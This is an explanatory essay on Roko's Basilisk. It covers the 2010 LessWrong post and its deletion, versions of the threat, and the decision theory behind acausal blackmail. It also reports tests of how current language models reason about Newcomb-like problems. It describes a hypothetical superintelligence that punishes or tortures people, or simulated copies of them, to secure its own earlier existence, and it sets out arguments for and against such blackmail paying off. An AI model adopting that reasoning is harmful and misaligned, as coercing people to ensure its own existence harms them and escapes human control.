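# Roko's Basilisk: whether a superintelligence could punish or revive past people, and what this assumes about consciousness

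## What Roko's Basilisk says and how it became known

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for not having helped to create it. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The imagined AI is a superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It does not exist yet and cannot send messages back to the present. Roko suggested that it might still influence people now, because anyone who can work out that it would later punish those who failed to help has a reason to help. This is usually called acausal blackmail, a threat that is supposed to work without any signal from the threatener because the target predicts what the threatener would do. Most people who answered Roko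 in 2010 thought the argument failed, and Yudkowsky thinks so too.

In many retellings, the superintelligence punishes a simulation, a computer model of a person's mind detailed enough to think and react as that person would. Whether this would harm anyone depends on whether the simulation is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. The superintelligence would not be punishing anyone if the simulation showed every outward sign of pain but felt nothing.

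### The post

The post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", was only partly about punishment. The day before, Roko had written about a problem among donors to Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). These donors worried about existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, and some had partners who threatened to leave over how much they gave away. RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopedia, describes Roko's solution in its article *Roko's basilisk*. The donor buys a lottery ticket and firmly commits to giving away any winnings. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality branches and every possible outcome happens in some branch, so some version of the donor wins and gives the money away.

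In the famous passage, Roko explains why a donor might need a way out. He wrote that if things go well, the resulting superintelligence "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their whole disposable income to the cause. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that may be against one's interests when the time comes. People who expected punishment would give more, and the extra money would make the good outcome more likely.

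Roko had a benevolent machine in mind. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. CEV is attractive because programmers would not have to give the machine a finished list of values, which might contain mistakes. The machine would work out where human wishes would converge. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, but according to RationalWiki, people were still discussing it as a current plan in 2010, the year of Roko's post. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) still gave CEV as a candidate for the best solution to the problem of an AI's values, but warned that it might be very difficult to implement.

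RationalWiki reconstructs why a machine built to serve human wishes might torture donors to its own cause, based on how many people would die if its arrival were delayed. More than 150,000 people die every day, so a machine that could prevent all those deaths would save about 55 million people by arriving one year sooner. If fear of punishment brought its arrival forward even slightly, a strict utilitarian, who judges acts only by the total welfare they produce, might accept the suffering of a comparatively small number of victims. Roko granted that this would be unjust, and called this kind of injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

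Roko's passage makes an odd choice of victims, which retellings tend to leave out. The machine spares the great majority who have never thought about existential risk, since a threat cannot influence people who do not know of it. It punishes people who already donate to reduce that risk, perhaps the less generous half of them. Roko added that donors who reason about the threat and give more because of it are even better targets, since the threat evidently works on them. On Roko's account, understanding the threat exposes a person to it, and the idea later got its name from this feature.

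### An argument against building the machine

Roko wrote the passage to argue that CEV is the wrong goal to build into an AI, not to raise money. He reasoned that an AI pursuing CEV might punish people as the passage describes, which he considered unacceptable. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than donations, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. He proposed replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk means existential risk).

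Popular accounts often reverse this argument. In The Conversation, *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents Roko's dilemma as a choice between helping to create an all-powerful AI, which guarantees our obsolescence, and refusing, which risks eternal punishment. CEV is not part of this dilemma. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, describes the idea as a benevolent AI that could coerce people into doing the right thing, namely building it. RationalWiki's article quotes Roko's wish to abandon CEV, yet introduces the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because the possible rewards and punishments are so large. On that reading, the basilisk is a reason to comply with the AI's threat.

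Both readings start from the claim that if people build this kind of machine, it will punish those who held back. One reading concludes that people should help build it, and the other, which was Roko's, that they should not build it. A reader who accepts all of Roko's reasoning, including that conclusion, does nothing for the machine and may well work against it, so the threat would be counterproductive.

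Besides warning designers, the post offered the lottery scheme as a way to meet the machine's demand cheaply. When a commenter asked whether Roko was really carrying out the scheme, he answered "sure". He seems to have taken the threat seriously enough to want designers to build a different machine and to want some protection for himself.

### Deletion, ban and fame

Yudkowsky replied furiously on 24 July, according to the references in the anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. Within four hours, by RationalWiki's account, he had deleted the post and all the discussion under it. He wrote in a notice left in its place that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers, and that this would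 justify removing it even if all the issues discussed "failed to be true, which is hopefully the case".

Outsiders understandably read fear into that "hopefully", since they had little else to go on. Yudkowsky banned the topic for a little over five years, until October 2015. Roko left the site and deleted his other posts. Moderators removed later threads as they appeared. Those threads mostly consisted of counterarguments, so anyone worried about the idea lost access to the best reasons for not worrying.

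For some months, people on LessWrong called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". One commenter had already compared the idea to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which images called basilisks, after the legendary creature whose glance kills, destroy the mind of anyone who looks at them. Another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. By then the ban was drawing attention to the idea it was meant to suppress. RationalWiki's editors had mentioned the idea in their article on LessWrong, and they wrote a separate article about it after distressed readers began to email them for help. That article was the main public source for several years. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which described LessWrong members as people for whom the idea was literally forbidden knowledge. The webcomic *xkcd*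 included a joke about it that November.

Yudkowsky explained the deletion on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had been shocked to see someone promptly publish an idea which that person believed would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it. He had always thought it plainly false that an AI pursuing CEV would torture anyone, but he worried that some variant in the wider class of similar ideas might survive the obvious objections. He treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning true or supposed knowledge that can harm those who learn it or others. He thought reading it could do nobody any good, so the probability that it was correct hardly mattered. He has also called the deletion "a huge mistake".

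Yudkowsky gave this explanation four years after the event, and he had the most reason to want a reasonable one on record. It fits his original 2010 reply fairly well, though not perfectly. In that reply he already doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough about a future superintelligence to become a target, which suggests he did not think Roko had succeeded. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil things, and he did not say that the CEV version was obviously wrong. It seems most likely that he was guarding against a possibility he could not rule out, in language that made it sound much more probable than he thought it was. The deletion is poor evidence that LessWrong's members believed the argument, and critics who said they did had little else to cite.

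### Four versions of the threat

Because the original post was gone, most people learned of the idea secondhand, and the retellings differ on whom the machine punishes and how. They differ most on simulations.

Roko's central passage does not mention simulations. He wrote that the world after a successful superintelligence might be a pleasant place for those who had ignored the problem and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers". Read plainly, this is about people who were alive in 2010 and are still alive when the machine arrives. In RationalWiki's paraphrase of the post, the AI might run simulations of people to forecast what they would do, then make the simulated people suffer for it, in the hope that the prospect would sway the originals. The threat in Roko's passage does not depend on simulated people suffering. A machine could use a simulation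 to forecast what a person will do and then punish that person in the ordinary way, or it could skip the forecast and use donation records to decide whom to punish.

In the version closest to Roko's words, the superintelligence punishes people who are still alive. This requires no other exotic technology, but the superintelligence has to be built within their lifetimes.

The version that most people know extends the threat to the dead. Here the machine makes a copy, a simulated person that matches a particular human's mind, and torments the copy. If the human has died, it must first carry out a reconstruction, which means building the copy from whatever traces remain. RationalWiki's editors allow for a victim who died decades or centuries earlier. In *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* the victim is a clone. A more recent blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, spells out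 the assumption that makes this a threat to the reader at all: a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so that making one amounts to bringing you back to life. (The blogger finds the whole idea unhinged.)

In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, published a related argument, "The AI in a box boxes you". An AI locked inside a computer tells its guard that it will simulate many copies of the guard and torture them unless the guard lets it out. Each copy will believe it is the guard, so the real guard cannot be sure of being the real one. Applied to the basilisk, the argument is that you may already be a simulated copy, and that the AI is watching to see what you decide. Roko did not use this argument, though writers often present it as part of his. It changes the problem considerably because, if it works, it threatens the person now thinking about it,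 and nobody has to be persuaded to care about a distant copy.

In the last version the machine no longer cares about humanity. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, replaces CEV with a simple drive to maximise some quantity that depends on the machine's own existence, and describes this as roughly the most common form on LessWrong by then. Such a machine might look for targets by searching the internet for people who had considered the threat and defied it, by simulating typical human minds as they think the matter through, or by simulating whole classes of beings in a similar position. It could then punish living people or copies. This version avoids the paradox of a benevolent machine that tortures people. It also rules out Roko's remedy, which was for designers to choose a better goal than CEV, because here they have already failed to give the machine the goal they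 wanted.

### The chain of premises

How many assumptions the threat needs depends on how finely one divides them. *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* puts the number at four or more, and RationalWiki's list runs to about a dozen. The following seven keep the main disputes apart:

1. A superintelligence of the relevant kind will exist.
2. Its policy can influence people who live before it does, because they can predict that policy well enough to act on it.
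3. It would carry out the threat, even though by then the punishment can no longer change what anyone did.
4. It can reach its target, either by finding a living person or by reconstructing a dead one.
5. A copy would suffer, which requires that a simulated person can be conscious.
6. The copy would be you, or would at least matter to you enough to affect what you do now.
7. The machine has the motives required: it wants to have existed sooner, or to exist in the first place, and is willing to hurt people for it.

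Each version of the threat needs every premise that applies to it, but not every version needs all seven. If the target is still alive when the machine arrives, premises 5 and 6 drop out, because nobody doubts that living people can suffer or that they are themselves. Premise 4 shrinks to the task of finding the person. Even good objections to copies therefore don't affect this version, which is the closest to Roko's own words. If you may already be the simulation, premise 6 drops out but premise 5 becomes critical, because if simulated people cannot be conscious, anyone who is conscious can conclude that they are not simulated.

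The premises can also conflict with one another, and RationalWiki notes an example in the version with copies of the dead. A benevolent machine makes its threat so that it will be built sooner, because people die every day before it can save them. But if it can reconstruct a dead donor so well that the copy is that donor, it can presumably do the same for everyone else who died too early, and give them all good lives. Their deaths would then be interruptions, and the machine would have much less reason to hurry, and so to threaten anyone. The more faithful the copies, the weaker premise 7 becomes for a machine that wants to save lives. A machine that cares only about its own existence does not have this problem.

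## The case that a future machine could blackmail people in the present

Defenders of the basilisk accept that a future machine cannot cause anything to happen today, but they claim it might still benefit from being the kind of machine whose predicted behaviour makes people help it. The idea comes from a dispute in decision theory, the study of how one should choose. That dispute is much older than Roko's post, and philosophers still disagree about it.

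### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969, a player sees an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what the player will do. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

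According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick held that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about this, and they give opposite answers. One treats the player's choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

- closed box alone: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

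Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 on average and both are worth $11,000. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

The opposing argument is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Taking both gains an extra $1,000 either way, so a player who follows causal decision theory, the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected physical effects, takes both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

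The basilisk has the same structure, with the machine as the player and people in the present as the predictors. They "fill the box" by helping to build the machine because they expect it to punish those who don't. By the time the machine has to choose, people have either helped or not, so it could save resources by punishing no one, just as Newcomb's player could take the extra $1,000. But if people can predict that the machine won't punish anyone, they have no reason to help, which is equivalent to the player finding the box empty.

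The threshold is only 50.05% because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If the help were worth a thousand times what the machine would lose by punishing, people would likewise have to predict the machine only a little better than chance. They would still have to do better than chance, because at exactly 50% the prediction is unconnected to the choice and gives no reason to take one box.

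### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on a language model, uses simple payoffs (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). If both players cooperate, each gets one point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets two points and the cooperator loses one. A player therefore does one point better by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect for this reason, they get nothing, when they could have had one point each by cooperating.

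Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you with the same information. The copy will do whatever you do, so you each get one point if you cooperate and nothing if you defect, and cooperating looks like the better choice. Under causal decision theory, you should still defect, because your choice does not cause the copy's choice.

Many people think this answer is wrong, and Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory partly to avoid it. The theory treats a decision as the output of a calculation that may run in more than one place. Two calculators of the same model will both display 56 for 7 × 8, although neither affects the other. Anyone who could choose that model's output would be choosing what both calculators display. A player using timeless decision theory therefore compares what would happen if this calculation output "cooperate" everywhere it runs with what would happen if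 it output "defect". When the other player is a copy, the comparison favors cooperating.

Timeless decision theory is one of several logical decision theories. The cryptographer Wei Dai developed another, updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later set out a third, functional decision theory. None of them supports cooperating indiscriminately. Under timeless decision theory, two players who are not copies can cooperate if both use the theory and each knows that the other does. Under the theory, a player should defect if the other player's choice has no connection with their own.

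The argument only requires the two players' calculations to match, so the players do not have to be in the same place or alive at the same time, and Roko relied on this. The most obvious reply to the basilisk is that punishing people would gain the machine nothing once it existed. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that players who defect against their own copies reason the same way, so most theories that reject this reasoning for the players also cast doubt on it for the machine. He thinks the basilisk fails for other reasons.

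### Alice and Bob

In the standard illustration, Alice has a complete copy of Bob's program, which will not start running until after she has decided whether to leave him a large sum of money. The program will do things she likes if she has left the money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice is certain that Bob will exist. She reads the program, works out what he would do in each case, and decides that she would mind the punishment more than losing the money. So she leaves him the money, although he has never sent her a message.

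The threat's effect on Alice is easy to explain if the punishment is a fixed instruction. She is responding to a fact about the future, just as she might move house because an engineer told her that a dam will fail. The difficulty begins when Bob can choose whether to punish.

Suppose the machine follows causal decision theory. When it starts running, the money is already either there or not. Punishing Alice would take effort and could not change what she did, so the machine would not punish her. Alice can see this in its program, so she keeps her money.

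Suppose instead that Bob follows timeless decision theory. Alice predicted his choice by working through his program, so in a sense the calculation he is making has already run in her head. If the result is to punish anyone who refuses, Alice reached the same result and paid. If the result is not to bother, she kept the money. Bob therefore does better with a policy of punishing, and if Alice responds as he expects, he never has to punish anyone.

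Bob can threaten Alice if he can do something she would dislike, such as harming her grandchildren or ruining a cause she cared about. He does not need to reconstruct her or even reach her. Such a threat could work on someone who expects to be long dead and thinks a simulation of them would be a stranger. Popular accounts concentrate on copies and tend to miss this.

But the example also assumes a lot. Alice has the whole program and knows that Bob will exist. Bob has to know that Alice modelled him accurately and that she would give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky has argued that a well-designed Alice would refuse on principle, which would leave Bob with no reason to threaten her.

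Bob also lacks an opportunity that Newcomb's player can have. The philosopher Simon Burgess argues that a player who hears about the game before the predictor has gathered its information should commit to taking one box, because doing so can influence the prediction. Even someone who reasons causally can accept this. Bob can't make such a commitment in time, because Alice makes her prediction before he exists. He would have to honour a commitment that he never made but would have liked to make. That requires either that he follow a logical decision theory from the start or that somebody else build the commitment into him.

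### When a policy of punishing pays

Even for a machine that reasons like the second Bob, punishing has to be worth the cost. Suppose that N people know about the threat and that h of them help only because of it. Each helper's contribution is worth v to the machine, and punishing one person who refuses costs it c. If nobody would have helped without the threat, the policy pays when

h × v > (N − h) × c

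In an invented example, 1,000 people know about the threat and 10 of them help because of it. If each person's help is worth 5 units to the machine, it gains 50. Punishing the other 990 uses 0.02 units each, or 19.8 in total, which leaves a net gain of 30.2. With these values, the machine would need at least four such helpers to make a small net gain. If the threat persuaded nobody, the machine would use 20 units to punish all 1,000 people and get nothing in return.

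The defenders' best point is that a superintelligence with enormous resources might lose very little by punishing people. If it lost a hundredth as much on each punishment as in the example, the gain from a single extra helper would cover the loss from all the punishments. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the machine reduces its loss further by carrying out the threat only in a small, randomly chosen share of the possible universes in which it exists. A one-in-ten chance of punishment would cut the expected loss in the example from 19.8 units to 1.98. It would also weaken the threat, but if the punishment is dreadful enough, a one-in-ten chance of it might frighten people almost as much.

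The number of extra helpers matters most, and it does not rise just because the threat takes few resources to carry out. It excludes people who would have worked on the machine anyway, and anyone who reacts to the threat by trying to stop the machine has to be subtracted. If an opponent sets the machine back as much as a helper advances it, each opponent cancels out one helper. Roko himself reacted by arguing that nobody should build the machine.

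### How much a person would have to know

The fullest later argument that the threat could work is *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, by a LessWrong user called Horosphere. Horosphere at first dismissed the basilisk, with some unease, because the future cannot cause the past, but began to take it seriously after learning about functional decision theory. The machine in the post has one goal, which is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can.

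The most important part of the defence answers the objection that Alice could read Bob's program, whereas nobody has the program of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that any human could model one well enough to become a target. Horosphere replies that nobody has to model the whole machine, because nearly all of its mind would have no bearing on whether it punishes people. That decision would depend on a short argument that a human can follow as well as a superintelligence can, which is roughly that people will help if they expect punishment, so the machine should punish.

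This is partly right. A chess player can predict that a strong program will capture an undefended queen without seeing its code, because the reason for the move is simple and the program is good at finding such moves. If the machine's decision really depended on one short argument, a person who understood the argument would be in much the same position as Alice.

The chess prediction can still fail if capturing the queen leads into a trap that the program has seen and the player has missed. Similarly, a superintelligence might follow the short argument and then find a consideration that overrides it. Horosphere discusses a version of this worry, in which the machine works through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. The reply is that under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the human concludes and what is rational for the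 machine to do, so if the machine can rationally discard the argument, the human was wrong to think it sound.

That seems correct, but it doesn't help the defence much, because the human may well be mistaken. The reply shows that a sound argument for punishing would commit the machine to punishing as well as persuade the human. But whether the argument is sound is still in dispute, and the fact that it is short doesn't settle the question.

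Another LessWrong user, Tailcalled, questioned whether a superintelligence would reason this way about the past. A machine that starts out with causal decision theory might rewrite itself so that others could trust it in later deals, but it would gain nothing by honouring deals from before it was switched on. Horosphere agrees if benefits are counted causally within a single universe, but answers that a policy of punishment could still increase the number of possible universes in which such machines exist. This may explain why a machine that already reasons acausally would continue to blackmail people, but not why a causal reasoner would adopt the policy.

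Horosphere also offers some evidence that the threat works, namely that the basilisk deeply disturbs many people and that some of them seem likely to act on it. Their fear would help the machine only if they acted on it, because in the sum above, someone who is frightened but does nothing is one more person to punish.

A commenter under *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposed testing the argument more strictly by writing a computer program for an agent that reasons its way into believing it can be blackmailed, then examining every step. This would show whether the short argument is sufficient by itself. Horosphere had avoided working through specific possible worlds, partly because no single one would settle the question and partly for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled".

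### Frightened people who build the punishment in

The threat could also come true through ordinary cause and effect. Suppose some engineers come to believe that somebody will eventually build a machine that punishes everyone who did not help build it. To avoid being punished, they start working on it themselves. Because they are building the machine they feared, they make punishing non-contributors one of its goals.

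This version avoids the hardest steps in the argument. The machine punishes people because its builders gave it that goal, so nobody has to predict how a superintelligence reasons, and the machine can follow causal decision theory. If the builders announce their plan while still recruiting, they are making an ordinary threat.

The argument resembles a bank run. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money rush to withdraw their own, and a sound bank can fail because enough people thought it would. Similarly, the punishing machine might become likely because enough capable people thought it was. Without that expectation, nobody would have this reason to build it.

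Bank runs happen partly because withdrawing money is easy and protects the person who does it. Building a superintelligence is very hard, and anyone able to build one could protect themselves much better by leaving the punishment out. If they included it, the machine might punish them too for not having done enough. (In Roko's post, even donors faced punishment if they gave less than their whole disposable income.) Anyone who feared a rival group's machine would usually do better to expose or obstruct the group. So this version of the argument requires builders who want the punishment for its own sake, or who are convinced that a rival will succeed and cannot be stopped. Such people could exist, but fear of the basilisk alone would not give most engineers a good reason to join them.

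### How present AI models reason about these problems

The acausal version needs a machine that takes logical decision theory seriously, and researchers have begun to test whether existing language models do. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some test understanding, for example by asking what causal decision theory would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would choose. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, models that understood decision theory better or scored higher on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box. In an informal test in June 2025, every model took one box.

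That post then reports tests of models from early 2026, with an added problem called the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but an inborn condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the condition. Causal and logical decision theories give no reason to abstain. According to the post's title, the major models took one box and chose to smoke, which fits logical decision theory better than it fits causal or evidential decision theory.

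Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company put Oesterheld's questions to its recent models and again found that the more capable ones agreed more with evidential decision theory. Giving a model more computing time to think also increased its agreement. The scoring covers only evidential and causal answers, so Anthropic also looked at the reasoning behind them. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. It concluded in 90 of these that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12 it thought they disagreed, and it gave functional decision theory's answer 10 times.

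One of those disagreements was about blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal that will cost $150 million and the recipient will refuse. Paying would be evidence that there was no scandal, but it would not prevent one. Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from a published paper and noted the expected answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its response. This is weak evidence of what the model would do if someone really tried to blackmail it, but it does suggest that a model can accept acausal reasoning and still refuse to pay a blackmailer.

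Further training can change which decision theory a model prefers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which theory is correct. To test whether training could push a model the other way, the experimenters had Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and scored each answer against others from the same batch. An answer that defected always scored one point more than it would have by cooperating, so the training rewarded defection. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, even in abstract discussion. The training was artificial, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in a commercial model. Still, the result counts against assuming that any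 sufficiently intelligent machine will end up with the decision theory that the basilisk needs.

Models vary more in how they play games than in their answers about theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and never cooperated at 100%.

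In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how another player will choose. Only two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, identified this score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Acausal cooperation makes sense only if the two players' reasoning is connected, and these models often acted on a connection that did not exist. A person who gives in to the basilisk after reading a short description of it may be making the same mistake.

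## The case that the threat would never be carried out

Critics give three main reasons to think the machine in Roko's story would not punish anyone. First, it would already have what it wanted, so on the standard view of rational choice it would gain nothing by punishing people. Second, on the less standard views that the basilisk relies on, people can refuse to give in to blackmail, and a threat that never works is not worth making. Third, nobody alive today can check what a future machine will do, so it could benefit from people's fear without ever carrying out the threat.

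### Punishing after the fact

Courts punish people partly to deter later offenders. The machine would have none to deter, because nobody can fail to help create it once it exists. A reputation for carrying out its threats might help it in dealings with other powerful agents. But people imagined this threat before the machine existed, so carrying it out would mostly show that the machine can be bound by other people's speculation. A machine that follows causal decision theory would therefore not punish anyone. In 2014, Yudkowsky called this lack of incentive the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

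Cold War strategists faced a similar difficulty. A government threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills millions of people and does not undo it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. Such a threat is hard to believe unless the threatener has given up the freedom to back down.

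The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 grew out of his work on whether a rational government could sincerely intend to retaliate. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. By the afternoon, drinking can only make you ill, so you won't do it. Kavka concluded that a rational person would foresee this and so could not form the intention. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that someone who has sincerely formed the intention should act on it and drink.

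The machine is like someone who wakes up that afternoon with the money already in the bank. Kavka's view implies that it should not drink the toxin, which here means not carrying out the punishment. Gauthier's view gives more support to the threat being carried out, but it applies to people who formed an intention the night before, and the machine did not exist then.

A machine that follows causal decision theory might still rewrite itself to keep such commitments. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example that shows why this would not help the basilisk. An agent will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent can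 expect 2 points instead of 1. After the copying, the theory recommends against the rewrite, because it would no longer affect the other version.

An agent that starts with causal decision theory and rewrites itself will generally correct its behaviour for problems that begin after the rewrite, but not for those that began earlier. The basilisk's problem begins before the machine is switched on. This supports Tailcalled's objection that a machine using causal decision theory would gain nothing by honouring deals made before it existed.

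### A Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is inexact because Newcomb's player does not know whether the closed box is full, while the machine knows that it exists and may be able to find out who helped. The machine's position is closer to a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent and the player can see the million dollars.

In that version, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind gives the player no new evidence about a box they can already see into. A machine that followed evidential decision theory and knew what people had done would therefore have no more reason to punish them than one that followed causal decision theory. (It might have a reason if it cared about other universes where it didn't know what people had done, as the machine in Horosphere's version does.) So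 the finding that capable language models tend to give evidential answers to Newcomb-like questions doesn't suggest that they would punish anyone.

Functional decision theory still recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the difference from causal decision theory with two similar formulas. In both, the agent looks for the option *a* with the highest expected value, E(V):

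- causal: E(V | do(my act = *a*))
- functional: E(V | do(the output of my decision procedure = *a*))

Here "do" means setting one variable in a model of the world to a chosen value, updating everything that depends on it, and leaving the rest unchanged. A causal agent sets only its own physical act, so the prediction stays the same. A functional agent sets the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in the predictor's model of the agent.

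Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent whose procedure is to take only the million-dollar box when it sees that the box is full will usually find it full, and wins $990,010 on average. An agent whose procedure is to take both boxes will usually find that box empty, and wins $11,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should leave the $1,000, even when it can see that both the $1,000 and the million are already there.

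The basilisk would have to reason in the same way. It would know that it already exists, but it would still spend resources on punishment because machines that decline to punish are less likely to have been built. It would therefore need functional decision theory or something close to it, and the people it threatens can use the same theory.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it will stop only if the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She is a perfect predictor and doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The target then receives a letter saying the program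 is running.

A target who follows causal or evidential decision theory pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she can safely blackmail anyone who follows either theory. Such people would pay beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

Someone who follows functional decision theory compares the results of two decision procedures. If the target's procedure is to pay, the blackmailer runs the program and the target loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, the blackmailer predicts the refusal and never runs the program, so the target loses nothing. The target should therefore refuse even after receiving the letter, although a perfect predictor would never have sent it to someone who would refuse.

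The calculation changes if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, while someone who pays always loses $1,000. Refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.1%. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. With an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and the theory recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

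Under functional decision theory, a person should refuse a blackmailer only if the blackmailer is good enough at avoiding people who won't give in. A reputation for refusing gives no protection against a careless blackmailer who threatens everyone.

### Retro blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, the target can't change the prediction once the letter arrives. Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case, retro blackmail, in which the prediction is based on an earlier version of the target. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

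The AI should take this chance to rewrite itself, because the researcher could work out from the original code that it would do so, and he would give up. But a causal AI refuses the rewrite, because the researcher is studying the old code and nothing the AI does now can affect that. If he is going to release the virus anyway, the AI would rather be able to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, on some ways of modelling the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

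They propose two changes to fix this. First, the AI should choose a whole policy, covering every situation it might observe, as updateless decision theory recommends. This alone makes the AI refuse in the simpler case where the researcher has its current code. Second, for retro blackmail, the AI must also recognise that its old code will make the same decision about the rewrite as it does. It then accepts the rewrite, and the researcher, who can predict this, has no reason to release the virus.

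### How the basilisk differs from these cases

Both blackmailers lose heavily if the target refuses, so a predictable refusal is enough to deter them. A superintelligence, by contrast, might lose very little by punishing people, though its losses could be larger than they first appear. Horosphere considers whether a friendly superintelligence elsewhere in the universe would attack one that tortured people. If the basilisk expected to lose a millionth of its territory this way, punishing people would be worthwhile only if it increased the share of possible worlds in which the basilisk existed by at least as much. Horosphere thinks it plausibly could, and that such machines may be too far apart ever to meet. Neither side can credibly estimate these gains and losses.

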